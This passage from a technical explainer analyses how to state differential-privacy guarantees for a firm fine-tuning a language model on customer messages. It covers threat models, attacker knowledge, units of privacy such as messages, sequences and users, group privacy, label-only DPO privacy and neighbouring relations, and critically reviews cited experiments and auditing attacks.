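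The gap is much wider for smaller batches. Steinke and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on PersonaChat, a dataset of casual conversations, using three batch sizes.

| Batch size | Standard ε | Linear estimate | ε measured by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The models predicted text about equally well in all three cases. A developer who relies on the standard ε would insist on the largest batch, but the other two columns suggest that batch size hardly matters. However, the attack results are only lower bounds, and Steinke and colleagues left the design of the strongest possible test records for language models to later work.

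Steinke and colleagues also found cases in which their estimate is too low. In one, adding a strong regulariser to a linear loss produces an ε of at least 2.274, where the estimate is 2.222. The excess is small, but the case is less unusual than it looks, because many fine-tuning runs use a much weaker version of the same regulariser, called weight decay. In another, maliciously chosen training data makes the model store its own history, and the leakage reaches the standard ε. They consider that unlikely in practice and say that their estimate cannot replace a rigorous analysis.

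So the firm should report the standard ε and may add the linear estimate if it labels that figure an estimate. Withholding the intermediate versions is still worthwhile. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that a trainer can often enforce a weaker threat model by computing its own gradients and publishing no checkpoints. They built a filter that drops suspicious records during DP-SGD without raising the provable ε. Under that weaker threat model, the filter brought the leakage that known attacks could detect close to zero. They call this a measure of resistance to current attacks, which better attacks could overturn.

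### What the attacker already knows

Some descriptions of differential privacy suggest that a threat model need not specify what else attackers know. The claim goes back to Dwork and McSherry, and *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) makes it precise: whatever else attackers know, they reach almost the same conclusions whether or not a particular person's data is in the dataset.

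For the (ε, δ) version, this needs a small enough δ. In the first proof, the bound on the chance of failure grows with n√δ, where n is the number of records. For the firm, n√δ is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. *On the `Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) gives a much milder condition, that δ be smaller than about ε²/n. With 100,000 messages and ε = 2, that threshold is 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the firm's δ of 10⁻⁶ is well below it.

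This theorem compares a world with the record to a world without it, and an attacker may still learn a great deal in both. Suppose the fine-tuned model reveals that the firm overcharged everyone on a certain tariff. Somebody who knows that a customer is on that tariff can now conclude that the firm overcharged that customer, but could have concluded this from the other customers' messages alone. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes "your secrets" from "secrets about you", and differential privacy protects only the former.

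Critics object that this distinction is less clear when records depend on one another. *Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage* (2019) argues that differential privacy withstands arbitrary prior knowledge only if all records are independent. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) measures how far an attacker's beliefs about a person can shift. If twins must have identical records, a guarantee of ε per record allows a shift of 2ε. If the data of all n people in a database are perfectly correlated, it allows a shift of nε.

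Public facts about a dataset can also weaken the protection that noise provides. *Blowfish Privacy* (2013) considers a table of k counts, each released with its own noise, and k − 1 publicly known equations linking them. An attacker can use the equations to estimate any one count from each of the noisy counts, then average these estimates to remove most of the noise.

Neither side has made a mathematical mistake. The original theorem covers correlated records too, but it only compares the outcomes with and without one record, and removing that record leaves the records correlated with it in place. An attacker who already knows 29 of a customer's 30 messages about a debt can learn little more from the model, but an attacker who knows none of them might learn about the debt from all 30 together. An attacker who knows every other record is therefore not always the worst case for the customer,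 which is why the next choice in the claim, the unit of privacy, matters.

The firm also cannot guarantee protection against every inference. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* restates the result that no mechanism can both limit what attackers with arbitrary outside knowledge infer and produce useful results. The firm can still leave the attacker's knowledge unrestricted in its claim, as the theorem allows, provided it describes the protection as covering a single message's contribution.

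### Prompts sent after training

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one training message. The guarantee does not cover a message that a customer types into the finished assistant, because that message is in neither dataset. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a model that changes an image's style but keeps its content. Its output is as sensitive as the input image, however privately the model was trained. The same is true of an assistant that summarises complaints.

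Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested this with GPT-2 Small. Bell fine-tuned the model with DP-SGD on 8,000 passages of Wikipedia text at δ = 10⁻⁶, with target ε values of 2, 4 and 8 and accounted values of 1.99, 4.00 and 8.00. Bell then gave each fine-tuned model 1,500 new passages and recorded its hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally from its input. (The "hidden state" setting above is different and concerns unpublished versions of a model.) For each passage, an attacker searched a collection of candidate texts for the one whose hidden state was closest to the recorded one. The attacker picked the right text every time, at all three values of ε.

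Bell expected this result, since DP-SGD adds noise during training but not when the model processes new input. The same text always produces the same hidden state, so a perfect match doesn't show that the DP guarantee failed. The attack requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary API users lack. The company that runs the model has this access, and so may anyone who obtains cached or logged hidden states. The attack also requires a collection that includes the right text, but not every attack does. In another experiment, on an ordinary GPT-2 Small, Bell trained a decoder that rebuilt 94% of 32-token passages word for word from the hidden states of all their tokens.

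Noise added to the hidden states would be a separate mechanism with a separate ε. Bell tried 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on several models. No setting both preserved the model's preferred next token at least half the time and limited the best attacker to a success rate of at most half.

A developer may also paste a few training messages into the prompt that precedes every conversation, because this often improves the answers. These examples never pass through DP-SGD, so ε does not cover them. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning on GPT-2 at matched accuracy, and found that membership inference worked much better against examples in prompts than against fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning changed only the last layer and a small classifier, so the size of the difference may not carry over to LoRA. The firm can use invented examples instead,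 or explicitly exclude prompts from the claim.

### The public text underneath

The firm starts from a model that another organisation trained on web text. DP-SGD treats this model as fixed and public. This approach has worked very well. Tramèr and colleagues report that the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, is about 39% for models trained from scratch with ε = 8, while models first trained on four billion web images reach 86.8% with ε = 1.

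Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a model "privacy-preserving" when it was pretrained on public web data and only fine-tuned with differential privacy. People post contact details for one purpose and do not expect a language model to repeat them for another. People also upload sensitive material by accident, or someone else uploads it about them. The model can memorise all of this. If someone found their address in its output and asked how a private model could leak it, the correct answer would be that their data was not in the part of the training data considered worth protecting. Tramèr and colleagues fear that such answers will make the public lose trust in differential privacy, including in uses such as the census.

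They also doubt that the accuracy figures carry over to sensitive data. Every category in CIFAR-10, a popular image benchmark for private learning, also appears in ImageNet, which many of the models had already trained on. Medical records may have no such counterpart on the web.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the privacy label matters even if all models trained on web text have this problem, with or without DP, because a developer who advertises privacy invites people to rely on it. They suggest training on curated sources such as Wikipedia or on data whose owners consented, but leave open whether models trained only on these would work nearly as well. In the meantime, the firm can avoid the misleading label by naming the data its guarantee covers.

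Rinberg and Pawelczyk (2024), in *When is Differentially Private Finetuning Private?*, argue that a model trained on the whole internet has so much background knowledge that ε and δ no longer convey how exposed the fine-tuning data is. They expect the guarantee to mean less when the private text resembles the pretraining text, especially for larger models, and want developers to report both the similarity and the model's size. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments on DP fine-tuning, and it proposes no measure of similarity.

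Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data is public, on text similar to that data (books, code and emails) and on dissimilar text (chat dialogues and German Wikipedia), then ran a membership inference attack. The scores below, for ε = 8, are the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

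| Method | Text unlike the pretraining data | Text like the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Prefix tuning (trains vectors placed before the input) | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Last layer only | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that text similar to the pretraining data is at greater risk. Overlap with that data made no further difference, as books in it averaged 0.76 and books held out from it averaged 0.77. However, the average gap is small, and the last-layer results point the other way.

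The study's average scores at ε = 0.1, 0.61 and 0.64, are also too high to come from properly protected training alone. Swapping a training text for an outside one changes two records, so if chance decided which text went into training, the odds of ranking the pair correctly are at most e^0.2, or 1.22 to 1. That caps the score at about 0.55. The excess may come from systematic differences between the two groups of texts, the comparison model that the attack uses, or an error in the DP training. Until somebody identifies the cause, the study is weak evidence about how much similarity matters at ε = 8.

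The theorem holds despite all these objections. The pretrained model is the same for both neighbouring datasets, so ε limits what fine-tuning adds about a message, whatever the model learned before. At ε = 8 the cap on the score is almost exactly 1, so none of the results in the table violates the guarantee. Similarity could affect how close a real attack comes to the limit. It could also mean that a message was exposed before fine-tuning, since the base model may already have memorised a complaint that a customer posted on a public forum.

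The firm could follow the advice of Rinberg and Pawelczyk only in part. Marek and colleagues measured similarity as a distance between numerical representations of the sentences, but this requires the pretraining data, which the makers of most large models do not publish. If the data for the firm's base model is unpublished, an honest entry would give the model's name and size and state that nobody outside its maker can check for overlap.

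### The firm's entry

Suppose that the firm trained on its own servers, that outsiders can reach the model only through a support chat, and that the maker of the base model keeps its training data secret. The threat-model part of the claim could then read:

"We trained the model on our own servers, and no other company received the messages. Customers have to trust our support staff and engineers, who can read the originals. The guarantee covers the final LoRA matrices and every saved version. Outsiders can use the model only through our support chat, but we do not use that restriction to claim a smaller ε. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows, provided the random numbers from our training stay secret. It limits how much any one training message can affect what the model reveals, but does not rule out conclusions drawn from other messages. It does not cover the text used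 to train the base model, which its maker has not disclosed, or anything customers type into the chat."

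## Choosing the unit of privacy in text

The firm's guarantee limits the influence of one training message. The firm needs to justify that choice because text, unlike a survey, does not come as one record per person. A developer can treat a token, a sentence, a block of fixed length, a document, a conversation or everything one person wrote as the unit. DP-SGD works with any of these units, and a privacy accountant can compute an ε for each, but the units differ in whom that ε protects.

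| Unit | Who can rely on ε as stated | Who gets less |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Somebody whose secret is one token long | Almost everybody |
| Sentence | Somebody whose secret appears in one sentence, once | Anyone whose name or story recurs |
| Fixed-length sequence | The author of a text that fits in one sequence and appears once | Authors of long or repeated texts |
| Document or message | Somebody who contributed one | A customer with 50 messages |
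| Conversation | Both parties to a single conversation | Customers who come back |
| Person | Every author, for everything they wrote | People whom several others write about |

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, consider words and sentences mostly inadequate as units of privacy. Removing one word or sentence from a dataset rarely hides anything private, except perhaps a password or social security number contained in a single record. They point out that the original definition of differential privacy was meant to cover all of a user's data.

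Small units can still be useful if the developer protects only the sensitive ones. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2021) proposed this for text, where most words are harmless. But somebody must know in advance which items are private, a criticism that *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) repeats from earlier work. Brown and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob asks about custody of her children. Bob's question reveals the divorce without mentioning it, so a filter that looks for names, numbers or the word "divorce" would miss the question.

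### Sequences of fixed length

Language models train on sequences of a set number of tokens, so the sequence is a convenient unit of privacy. Google used it for VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. It applied DP-SGD throughout pre-training, on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. They chose this length to save computation, which allowed the very large batches that private training needs, and not to reflect how much one person writes.

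After data preparation, a sequence does not correspond to one person. The preparation splits long documents into several sequences and packs short documents into shared ones. Sharing a sequence is good for the short documents' authors, because the unit then covers all of them together, but a document that straddles a boundary ends up in two sequences. Google also sampled documents from better sources more often, up to seven times in the worst case and fewer than three times for most sources. Sinha and colleagues state that they count repeated sequences as separate units.

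When the unit is a sequence, it exists only after the text has been prepared for training. The guarantee compares two datasets that differ in one sequence and are otherwise identical. If the software fills sequences in order and an author withholds a web page, all the later text moves up and many sequences change. So the guarantee does not directly compare training with the page to training without it.

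The sequence-level guarantee is still useful. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without DP showed some. A 100-token passage fits easily into a 1,024-token unit, so this is the kind of leak that the guarantee addresses best.

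If the firm splits long messages every 512 tokens, or if its ticketing system quotes the earlier exchange under every new message, one complaint ends up in several records. The firm should then describe its ε of 2 as applying to a record, not a message.

### Several records from one person

Group privacy, the weaker guarantee that a one-record guarantee implies for several records, follows from applying the definition repeatedly. Let D₀ be the firm's dataset, and let D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ be the datasets that remain after removing a customer's k messages one at a time. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so

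Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

Putting the second line into the first gives

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

After k steps, the factor is e^(kε) and the additive term is (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ. The sum has k terms, and the last is the largest, so the additive term is at most k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. A mechanism that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is therefore (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ)-private for k records.

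δ grows much faster than ε, because each additional message multiplies the δ accumulated so far by e^ε. For a customer with 5 messages, the firm's ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ become ε = 10 and δ ≈ 0.015 under the simpler bound, or δ ≈ 0.0034 under the exact sum. At eight messages even the exact sum exceeds 1, so the formula gives no guarantee for a customer with 50 messages.

VaultGemma has the same problem on a smaller scale. Under the simple bound, a one-sequence document that Google sampled seven times has ε = 14 and δ of about 10⁻⁴. If the document fills two sequences, the group has 14 members and δ exceeds 1.

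The general formula does not depend on the mechanism, so it is often pessimistic. For DP-SGD, Ganesh published a much tighter calculation in 2024 that accounts for the random number of a customer's messages in each batch. With a sampling rate of 0.01, a customer with 5 messages has none in about 95% of the firm's batches. By a rough estimate, this approach gives such a customer an ε somewhat above 10 with δ still at 10⁻⁶, so most of the increase in δ came from the looseness of the general formula.

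The customer with 50 messages would have weak protection even under a tighter privacy analysis. In the worst case, all 50 gradients reach the clipping norm C and point the same way. Over 1,000 steps, they enter batches about 500 times and contribute about 500C in total, while the noise added over those steps has a standard deviation of about 32C. The customer's contribution is therefore about 16 times the standard deviation of the noise, which corresponds to an ε of more than 100.

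### Sentences against documents

A developer can avoid group privacy by making the unit larger from the start. This makes training harder, an effect Vu and colleagues measured for translation. They fine-tuned mLongT5, a multilingual model built for long texts, with either a sentence or a whole document as the unit.

| Dataset | Text | Sentences | Documents | ε values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSD | Invented business conversations, Japanese to English | 20,000 | 670 | 400, 40, 10, 1 |
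| MAIA | Real customer support conversations, German to English, with artificial names | 13,380 | 355 | 990, 99, 10, 1 |
| Europarl | European Parliament speeches, German to English | 1,454,229 | 143,706 | 3,130, 313, 10, 1 |

The odd-looking ε values are 1 and 10 multiplied by the number of lines in the longest document, which is how ε scales under group privacy if one ignores δ. Vu and colleagues also trained every model without differential privacy for comparison.

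Joining sentences into documents leaves far fewer records, and each one enters a larger share of the batches. On MAIA, the sentence-level runs drew about 1,024 of 13,380 sentences per batch, or 8%. The document-level runs drew about 256 of 355 documents, or 72%. The document-level runs also made more passes over the data, and they had to add much more noise to reach the same ε.

The document-level models translated worse as a result. When Vu and colleagues tested the MAIA models on single sentences, the sentence-level model scored about 35 on BLEU at ε = 10, while every document-level model scored low. On Europarl, the document-level model broke down even at ε = 3,130, and one of its translations was mostly the speaker's name repeated hundreds of times. Training first on a large public translation dataset improved quality a lot, but the improvement may have come only from the public data.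 On BSD at ε = 1, the private document-level model scored about 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the same as before it had seen any private data.

To measure leakage, Vu and colleagues ran a membership inference attack that flags a sentence as training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold. They scored the attack by its detection rate minus its false positive rate. On MAIA without DP, the attack scored about half as high against the document-level models as against the sentence-level model. With DP, the document-level models showed no leakage. On BSD without DP, the document-level model with public pre-training leaked almost as much as the sentence-level model. With DP, it leaked slightly at ε = 400 and almost nothing at ε = 10. On Europarl, no model trained with DP showed leakage.

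Vu and colleagues also measured what share of the names, addresses and similar details in the sampled training sentences fell in sentences the attack correctly flagged. On MAIA, the sentence-level model exposed about 80% of these details without DP and 40% at ε = 10. The document-level models exposed less than 25% without DP and none with DP. They conclude that document-level training resists attacks better.

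Their experiments support this only weakly. The attack applied the threshold from the non-private sentence-level model to all the other models. A document-level model that translates single sentences badly has a large error on all of them, so the attack flags nothing and finds no personal details, as it would with a useless model. An attacker who flagged sentences by tossing a coin would be counted as exposing about half of the details, so 40% at ε = 10 is no evidence of a leak. The attack also only confirms sentences that the attacker already has. Vu and colleagues say that proving their claim about related sentences would take an attack that exploits the relations.

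The case for the larger unit therefore rests on the definition, since ε = 10 limits the influence of a whole conversation when applied at the document level but not at the sentence level. The experiments show the resulting loss of utility, which was severe for datasets of a few hundred conversations.

### Whether dependent sentences break the guarantee

Vu and colleagues give a different reason for preferring documents. They say that DP assumes independent records and that repetition, such as a customer's name appearing in two lines, violates this assumption.

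The sentence-level inequality holds even when several sentences contain the same name, because the definition does not depend on how the sentences were produced. The proof for DP-SGD needs each sentence's clipped gradient to have length at most C, which is true whatever the other sentences contain.

A sentence-level guarantee is weaker when applied to a whole customer, even if the customer's sentences are independent. If a customer's 30 lines were unrelated, they would still be 30 records, so the guarantee for the customer's whole participation would be the one for a group of 30.

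In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) trace the belief that DP assumes records are independent to a series of papers that began in 2011. Kifer and Machanavajjhala wrote in 2012 that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth". In 2016, Liu and colleagues claimed that existing DP guarantees hold only if records are independent, and McSherry published a long rebuttal.

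Tschantz and colleagues explain how people could disagree about whether differential privacy (DP) requires assumptions about the data. Suppose Ada and her son Byron both answer a private survey about a genetic disease. Changing Ada's answer on the form leaves Byron's the same, so the log-probability of any survey result shifts by at most ε. This is an intervention, as in an experiment, and DP bounds its effect without any assumption about the data. Learning Ada's answer also gives information about Byron's, because the two are correlated, so the limit is 2ε, as it is for twins with identical records. DP limits the shift from learning an answer to ε only under an extra assumption, such as independent records.

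Tschantz and colleagues prefer the first, causal reading. They grant that the other is useful to someone who fears what a study will reveal about people like them, since that person gains little by staying out alone and would have to persuade others to stay out too. Researchers still disagree about whether privacy should cover more than what McSherry calls "your secrets". Kifer and Machanavajjhala start from the view that a privacy definition should hide all evidence that a person took part.

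A developer needs to count how many records change when one customer's data is removed, but does not need to claim or check that the messages are independent.

### Protecting everything a person wrote

The most direct way to account for how many records each person contributes is to make the person the unit. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of doing this with LoRA on GPT-2 small. One dataset is the Enron email collection, with the sender as the unit. The median sender wrote 2 of the 240,173 training emails, the average sender about 13, and the most prolific 5,049. No single record-level ε could describe the protection of both the median sender and the most prolific one. The other dataset, BookSum, consists of book summaries and does not name the authors, so the unit is a book.

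In the first method, the developer keeps at most k records per person, runs ordinary DP-SGD and adds enough noise to protect any group of k records, using Ganesh's calculation. The second, user-wise DP-SGD, changes the training step:

1. Draw a random batch of people instead of records.
2. Pick several records from each person and average their gradients.
3. Clip each person's average to length C.
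4. Add up the clipped averages and add noise.

Each person now changes the sum by at most C, however much they wrote, and the usual accountant applies with people in place of records. The table gives the perplexity of the fine-tuned models, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| ε | Enron, group privacy | Enron, user-wise | BookSum, group privacy | BookSum, user-wise |
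|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

Chua and colleagues conclude that user-wise DP-SGD is better, and they report that Charles and colleagues independently found the same on larger datasets. But the gaps are tiny, and the order reverses in the last row of BookSum. Noise and the number of records per person both affect perplexity much more than the choice of method. Without noise, both methods reach a perplexity of about 19 on the emails, so protecting each sender worsens perplexity considerably even at ε = 8. With group privacy at ε = 8, going from 2 emails per sender to 10 improved perplexity from 30.13 to 28.51. At ε = 1, 5 emails worked better than either 2 or 10, because each extra record adds new text but also requires more noise.

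They tested a third method, by Asi and Liu, which has the best theoretical guarantees. It adds less noise when different people's gradients are close together. For it to beat the simpler method in most settings, the distance between gradients had to be less than a tenth of the clipping norm, but on these datasets the distance was about equal to the norm. All of these ε values need the same qualification as those of Yu and colleagues, because the code shuffled the data while the accountant assumed independent draws.

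The firm can estimate how much more noise user-wise DP-SGD would require. Suppose it samples 1,000 customers per batch and keeps its 1,000 steps. Because it has only 5,000 customers, each one enters a given batch with probability 0.2 instead of 0.01. To keep ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise multiplier has to rise from about 1 to about 14. Averaging several messages per customer makes each contribution less variable and recovers some accuracy, and the firm could also train for fewer steps. Capping each customer at five messages and using group privacy would leave at most 25,000 of the 100,000 messages for training.

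If the result is too inaccurate, the firm has to justify either accepting a larger ε for each customer or keeping the message as the unit and telling its heavier users that the stated ε does not cover their messages as a whole. The first option is easier to defend when some customers wrote 50 messages, because an ε of 8 per customer gives them a much stronger guarantee than an ε of 2 per message.

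### What other people write about somebody

Chua and colleagues removed forwarded emails from the Enron data because a forwarded email contains text its sender did not write, which complicates the accounting. Brown and colleagues argue that this difficulty arises in nearly all text. In their example, Alice texts Bob and Charlie about her divorce, and Bob then discusses it with Charlie. If the unit is the author, Alice's guarantee compares the full dataset with one that lacks her messages, but both datasets include Bob's messages about her divorce. A model that reveals the divorce because of what Bob wrote therefore does not violate Alice's guarantee.

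The author-level unit still gives Alice some protection. If Bob is the only other person who mentions the divorce, removing both authors removes every mention of it, so group privacy applies with ε = 4 when the per-author guarantee is ε = 2. The same reasoning applies to a case Brown and colleagues found in the Enron emails, where an employee emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague. She wrote none of the emails, but if the number appears only in her husband's, the per-author ε limits what the model reveals about it.

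The protection weakens as more people write about the same thing. With three authors, ε is 6, and with eight, the general formula puts the firm's δ above 1. Brown and colleagues point out that the number of people who know a secret is a poor guide to how sensitive it is. More than 300 journalists corresponded for a year about the Panama Papers, leaked documents on offshore companies, before publishing anything. No author-level guarantee of useful strength would have protected a secret that so many people wrote about.

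Making the conversation the unit helps when the dataset contains both sides of an exchange, because replies that repeat a customer's details then belong to the same unit as the customer's messages. It fails when Bob and Charlie discuss Alice in a separate conversation. Brown and colleagues say that ideally the unit would be the secret itself, so that removing every mention of Alice's divorce would change the model little. Developers would then have to find every mention, but DP became attractive because it works without their having to recognise sensitive content. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train public language models only on text that its authors meant for the public.

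That conclusion is stronger than their argument requires. They agree that the formal guarantee holds regardless of how people's texts relate to each other, and that a person is better off if the developer uses DP. They object to calling the result "privacy-preserving" without qualification. The firm can answer this objection by saying what the unit leaves out. For example, a customer who writes "my husband lost his job, so we can't pay" has put her husband's situation into the firm's data, and if he and their daughter write about it too, the fact is in three customers' records.

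### Protecting only the preference label

A unit can also be much smaller than a record when the rest of the record is public. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between two answers. DP-SGD is poorly suited to DPO. The prompts often come from public sources and a model writes the answers, so a person's only private contribution may be the label marking which answer they preferred. On a political or ethical question, that label can reveal their beliefs. Two datasets are neighbours under this definition if they differ in one flipped label, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the text.

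The method, PrivDPO, exploits the structure of the DPO gradient. For a given prompt and pair of answers, the gradient always lies on the same line, whichever answer the person preferred. The label only decides the position on that line, which is a number ψ between 0 and 1 for one label and ψ − 1 for the other. PrivDPO leaves the rest of the gradient alone and randomises the position. With c = 1/(e^ε − 1), it uses

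ψ + c with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and ψ − 1 − c otherwise.

The opposite label produces the same two positions with the probabilities swapped, so neither position is more than e^ε times as likely under one label as under the other, and no δ is needed. The offset c makes the average position ψ, so the noise does not bias training. At ε = 1, about 73% of the updates go towards the answer that the person preferred, and the rest go the other way.

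Ordinary DPO usually starts with a round of training on the preferred answers alone, which would reveal the labels before the protected stage begins. The proposal replaces that round with training on both answers equally.

After ordinary DPO with a dataset of 161,000 rated dialogues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, favoured the human-preferred answer in 64.8% of test pairs. PrivDPO reached 63.6% at ε = 1 and 59.4% at ε = 0.5, while DP-SGD reached only 55% at ε = 16. The comparison gives PrivDPO an advantage, because its ε covers only the label, whereas DP-SGD's also covers the prompt and both answers. It does show how much accuracy a developer can keep by protecting only the label, if the prompt and answers really are public.

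Protecting only the labels is not enough for the firm's customer messages. The PrivDPO proposal warns that this protection is insufficient when prompts or answers contain sensitive information. The firm could use PrivDPO if its staff rated answers to invented questions, but the guarantee would cover each label separately, not all the labels from one person. Each label enters training once, and the εs of one person's labels add up, so at ε = 1 per label, a member of staff who rated 100 pairs would have an ε of 100.

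## Choosing the neighbouring relation

A differential-privacy claim must state its neighbouring relation, which defines the pairs of datasets being compared, because the same training run with the same noise can have a different ε under each relation. Most DP-SGD claims compare a dataset that contains a record with one that lacks it. PrivDPO hides a label, so it compares two datasets of equal size that differ only in that label.

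### Three ways to differ in one record

| Relation | How the two datasets differ | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Add-or-remove | One has an extra record | Whether the record is there at all |
| Replace-one | One record has different content | What a record says, if the attacker knows it is there |
| Zero-out | A blank stands in place of one record | What the record contributed, but not how many entries there are |

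Researchers also call add-or-remove "unbounded" DP and replace-one "bounded" DP, because only add-or-remove lets the size of the dataset change (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*).

Suppose a customer complains on a public forum that the firm's support desk ignored three messages. The complaint reveals that the messages exist, and an attacker may also know that the firm trained on all its messages. Hiding their presence in the training data is then pointless. The attacker wants to know whether they were about an unpaid debt or a broken kettle, so the relevant neighbouring relation is the one that replaces one record with another.

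Zero-out is a technical device that replaces a record with a blank one whose gradient is always zero. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) explains that training with fixed-size batches needs the number of records to equal the batch size times the number of batches. Removing a record breaks this condition, so the procedure cannot be analysed under add-or-remove, whereas replacing it with a blank keeps the count intact. With Poisson sampling, zero-out and add-or-remove give the same ε, because a blank record and a missing record both add nothing to the sum of gradients.

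### How the choice changes ε

In a run that uses the whole dataset at each of 100 steps, with σ = 20, removing a record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C per step. Replacing a record can change the sum by 2C, if the old and new clipped gradients both have norm C and point in opposite directions. The noise is the same in both cases, so μ is twice as large under replacement.

| Relation | Largest change in the sum | μ per step | μ after 100 steps | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
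|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-or-remove or zero-out | C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Replace-one | 2C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.4 |

The ε values come from the formula for the Gaussian mechanism. At μ = 0.5 and ε = 2, it gives

δ = Φ(−3.75) − e² · Φ(−4.25) = 0.0000884 − 0.0000790 = 0.0000094.

At μ = 1 and ε = 4.4, it gives

δ = Φ(−3.9) − e^4.4 · Φ(−4.9) = 0.0000481 − 0.0000390 = 0.0000091.

Both are just under 10⁻⁵. An attacker who accepts 1% false positives can detect that a record is present at most 3.4% of the time, but can tell which of two possible contents a record has up to 9.2% of the time.

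The doubling of μ is a worst case. Clipping limits only the length of each gradient, so the proof has to cover two gradients that point in opposite directions. Two messages that differ in a single word probably have similar gradients, and swapping one for the other may change the sum by less than removing the message would.

### Converting between relations

A developer who knows only the add-or-remove figures can still derive a replace-one guarantee. Replacing a record is equivalent to removing the old one and adding the new one, so group privacy for two changes applies. Steinke notes that an (ε, δ) guarantee under add-or-remove implies a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee under replace-one. Conversely, a replace-one guarantee implies an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε and δ if the procedure accepts a blank as a replacement.

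The conversion turns the firm's add-or-remove guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ into ε = 4 and δ = 8.4 × 10⁻⁶. For the converted δ to be 10⁻⁶, the firm would have to start from one with a smaller δ, which would raise the converted ε above 4.5.

A direct calculation gives a tighter bound than the general conversion. By a rough estimate, the firm's run has a replace-one ε of about 3 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The general conversion must hold for every mechanism, including one whose most revealing outputs are evidence both for the old record and against the new one. In the firm's run, a message enters only about 10 of the 1,000 batches. The evidence that the old message was there comes mainly from those 10 steps, and the evidence that the new message was not there comes mainly from the others. The two kinds of evidence are rarely strongest together, so the total is less than double.

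Doubling ε while keeping δ fixed is not safe either, because ε can more than double. In the full-batch example, it went from 2.0 to 4.4. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect, especially when the sampling rate is high and the noise is low.

Most DP libraries, including Opacus, calculate ε under add-or-remove. Pradhan and colleagues adapted Microsoft's accountant to replace-one with Poisson sampling and published the code. Replace-one accounting is less settled in general. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with Laplace rather than Gaussian noise, finding the worst case may require checking several pairs of datasets. Its replace-one accountant for Gaussian noise did not generally improve on the older Rényi method.

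### Attacks on the content of a known record

Pradhan and colleagues tested whether the gap between the relations appears in real attacks. They trained many models, half with a target record z and half with a substitute z′ in its place, and had an attacker guess which of the two records each model was trained on. They used the attacker's error rates to calculate a lower bound on ε and compared it with the ε calculated under each relation.

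The strongest test used an artificial dataset in which z always produced a gradient of length C, z′ always produced its negative, and every other record produced a zero gradient. Across 25,000 runs of 500 steps each, at δ = 10⁻⁵, the measured ε was higher than the add-or-remove ε and close to the replace-one ε.

The next experiments used real datasets and gave the attacker two levels of power. In the crafted-gradient attack, the attacker chose the gradients of z and z′ directly, picking the weight that training changes least and pushing it by +C for z and −C for z′. This method adapts the attack that Cebere and colleagues used when the model's intermediate versions were hidden. In the crafted-record attack, the attacker could only choose a record to replace z: an altered input, the same input with a wrong label, or a natural example whose gradient pointed away from that of z. Each measurement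 used 2,500 trained models.

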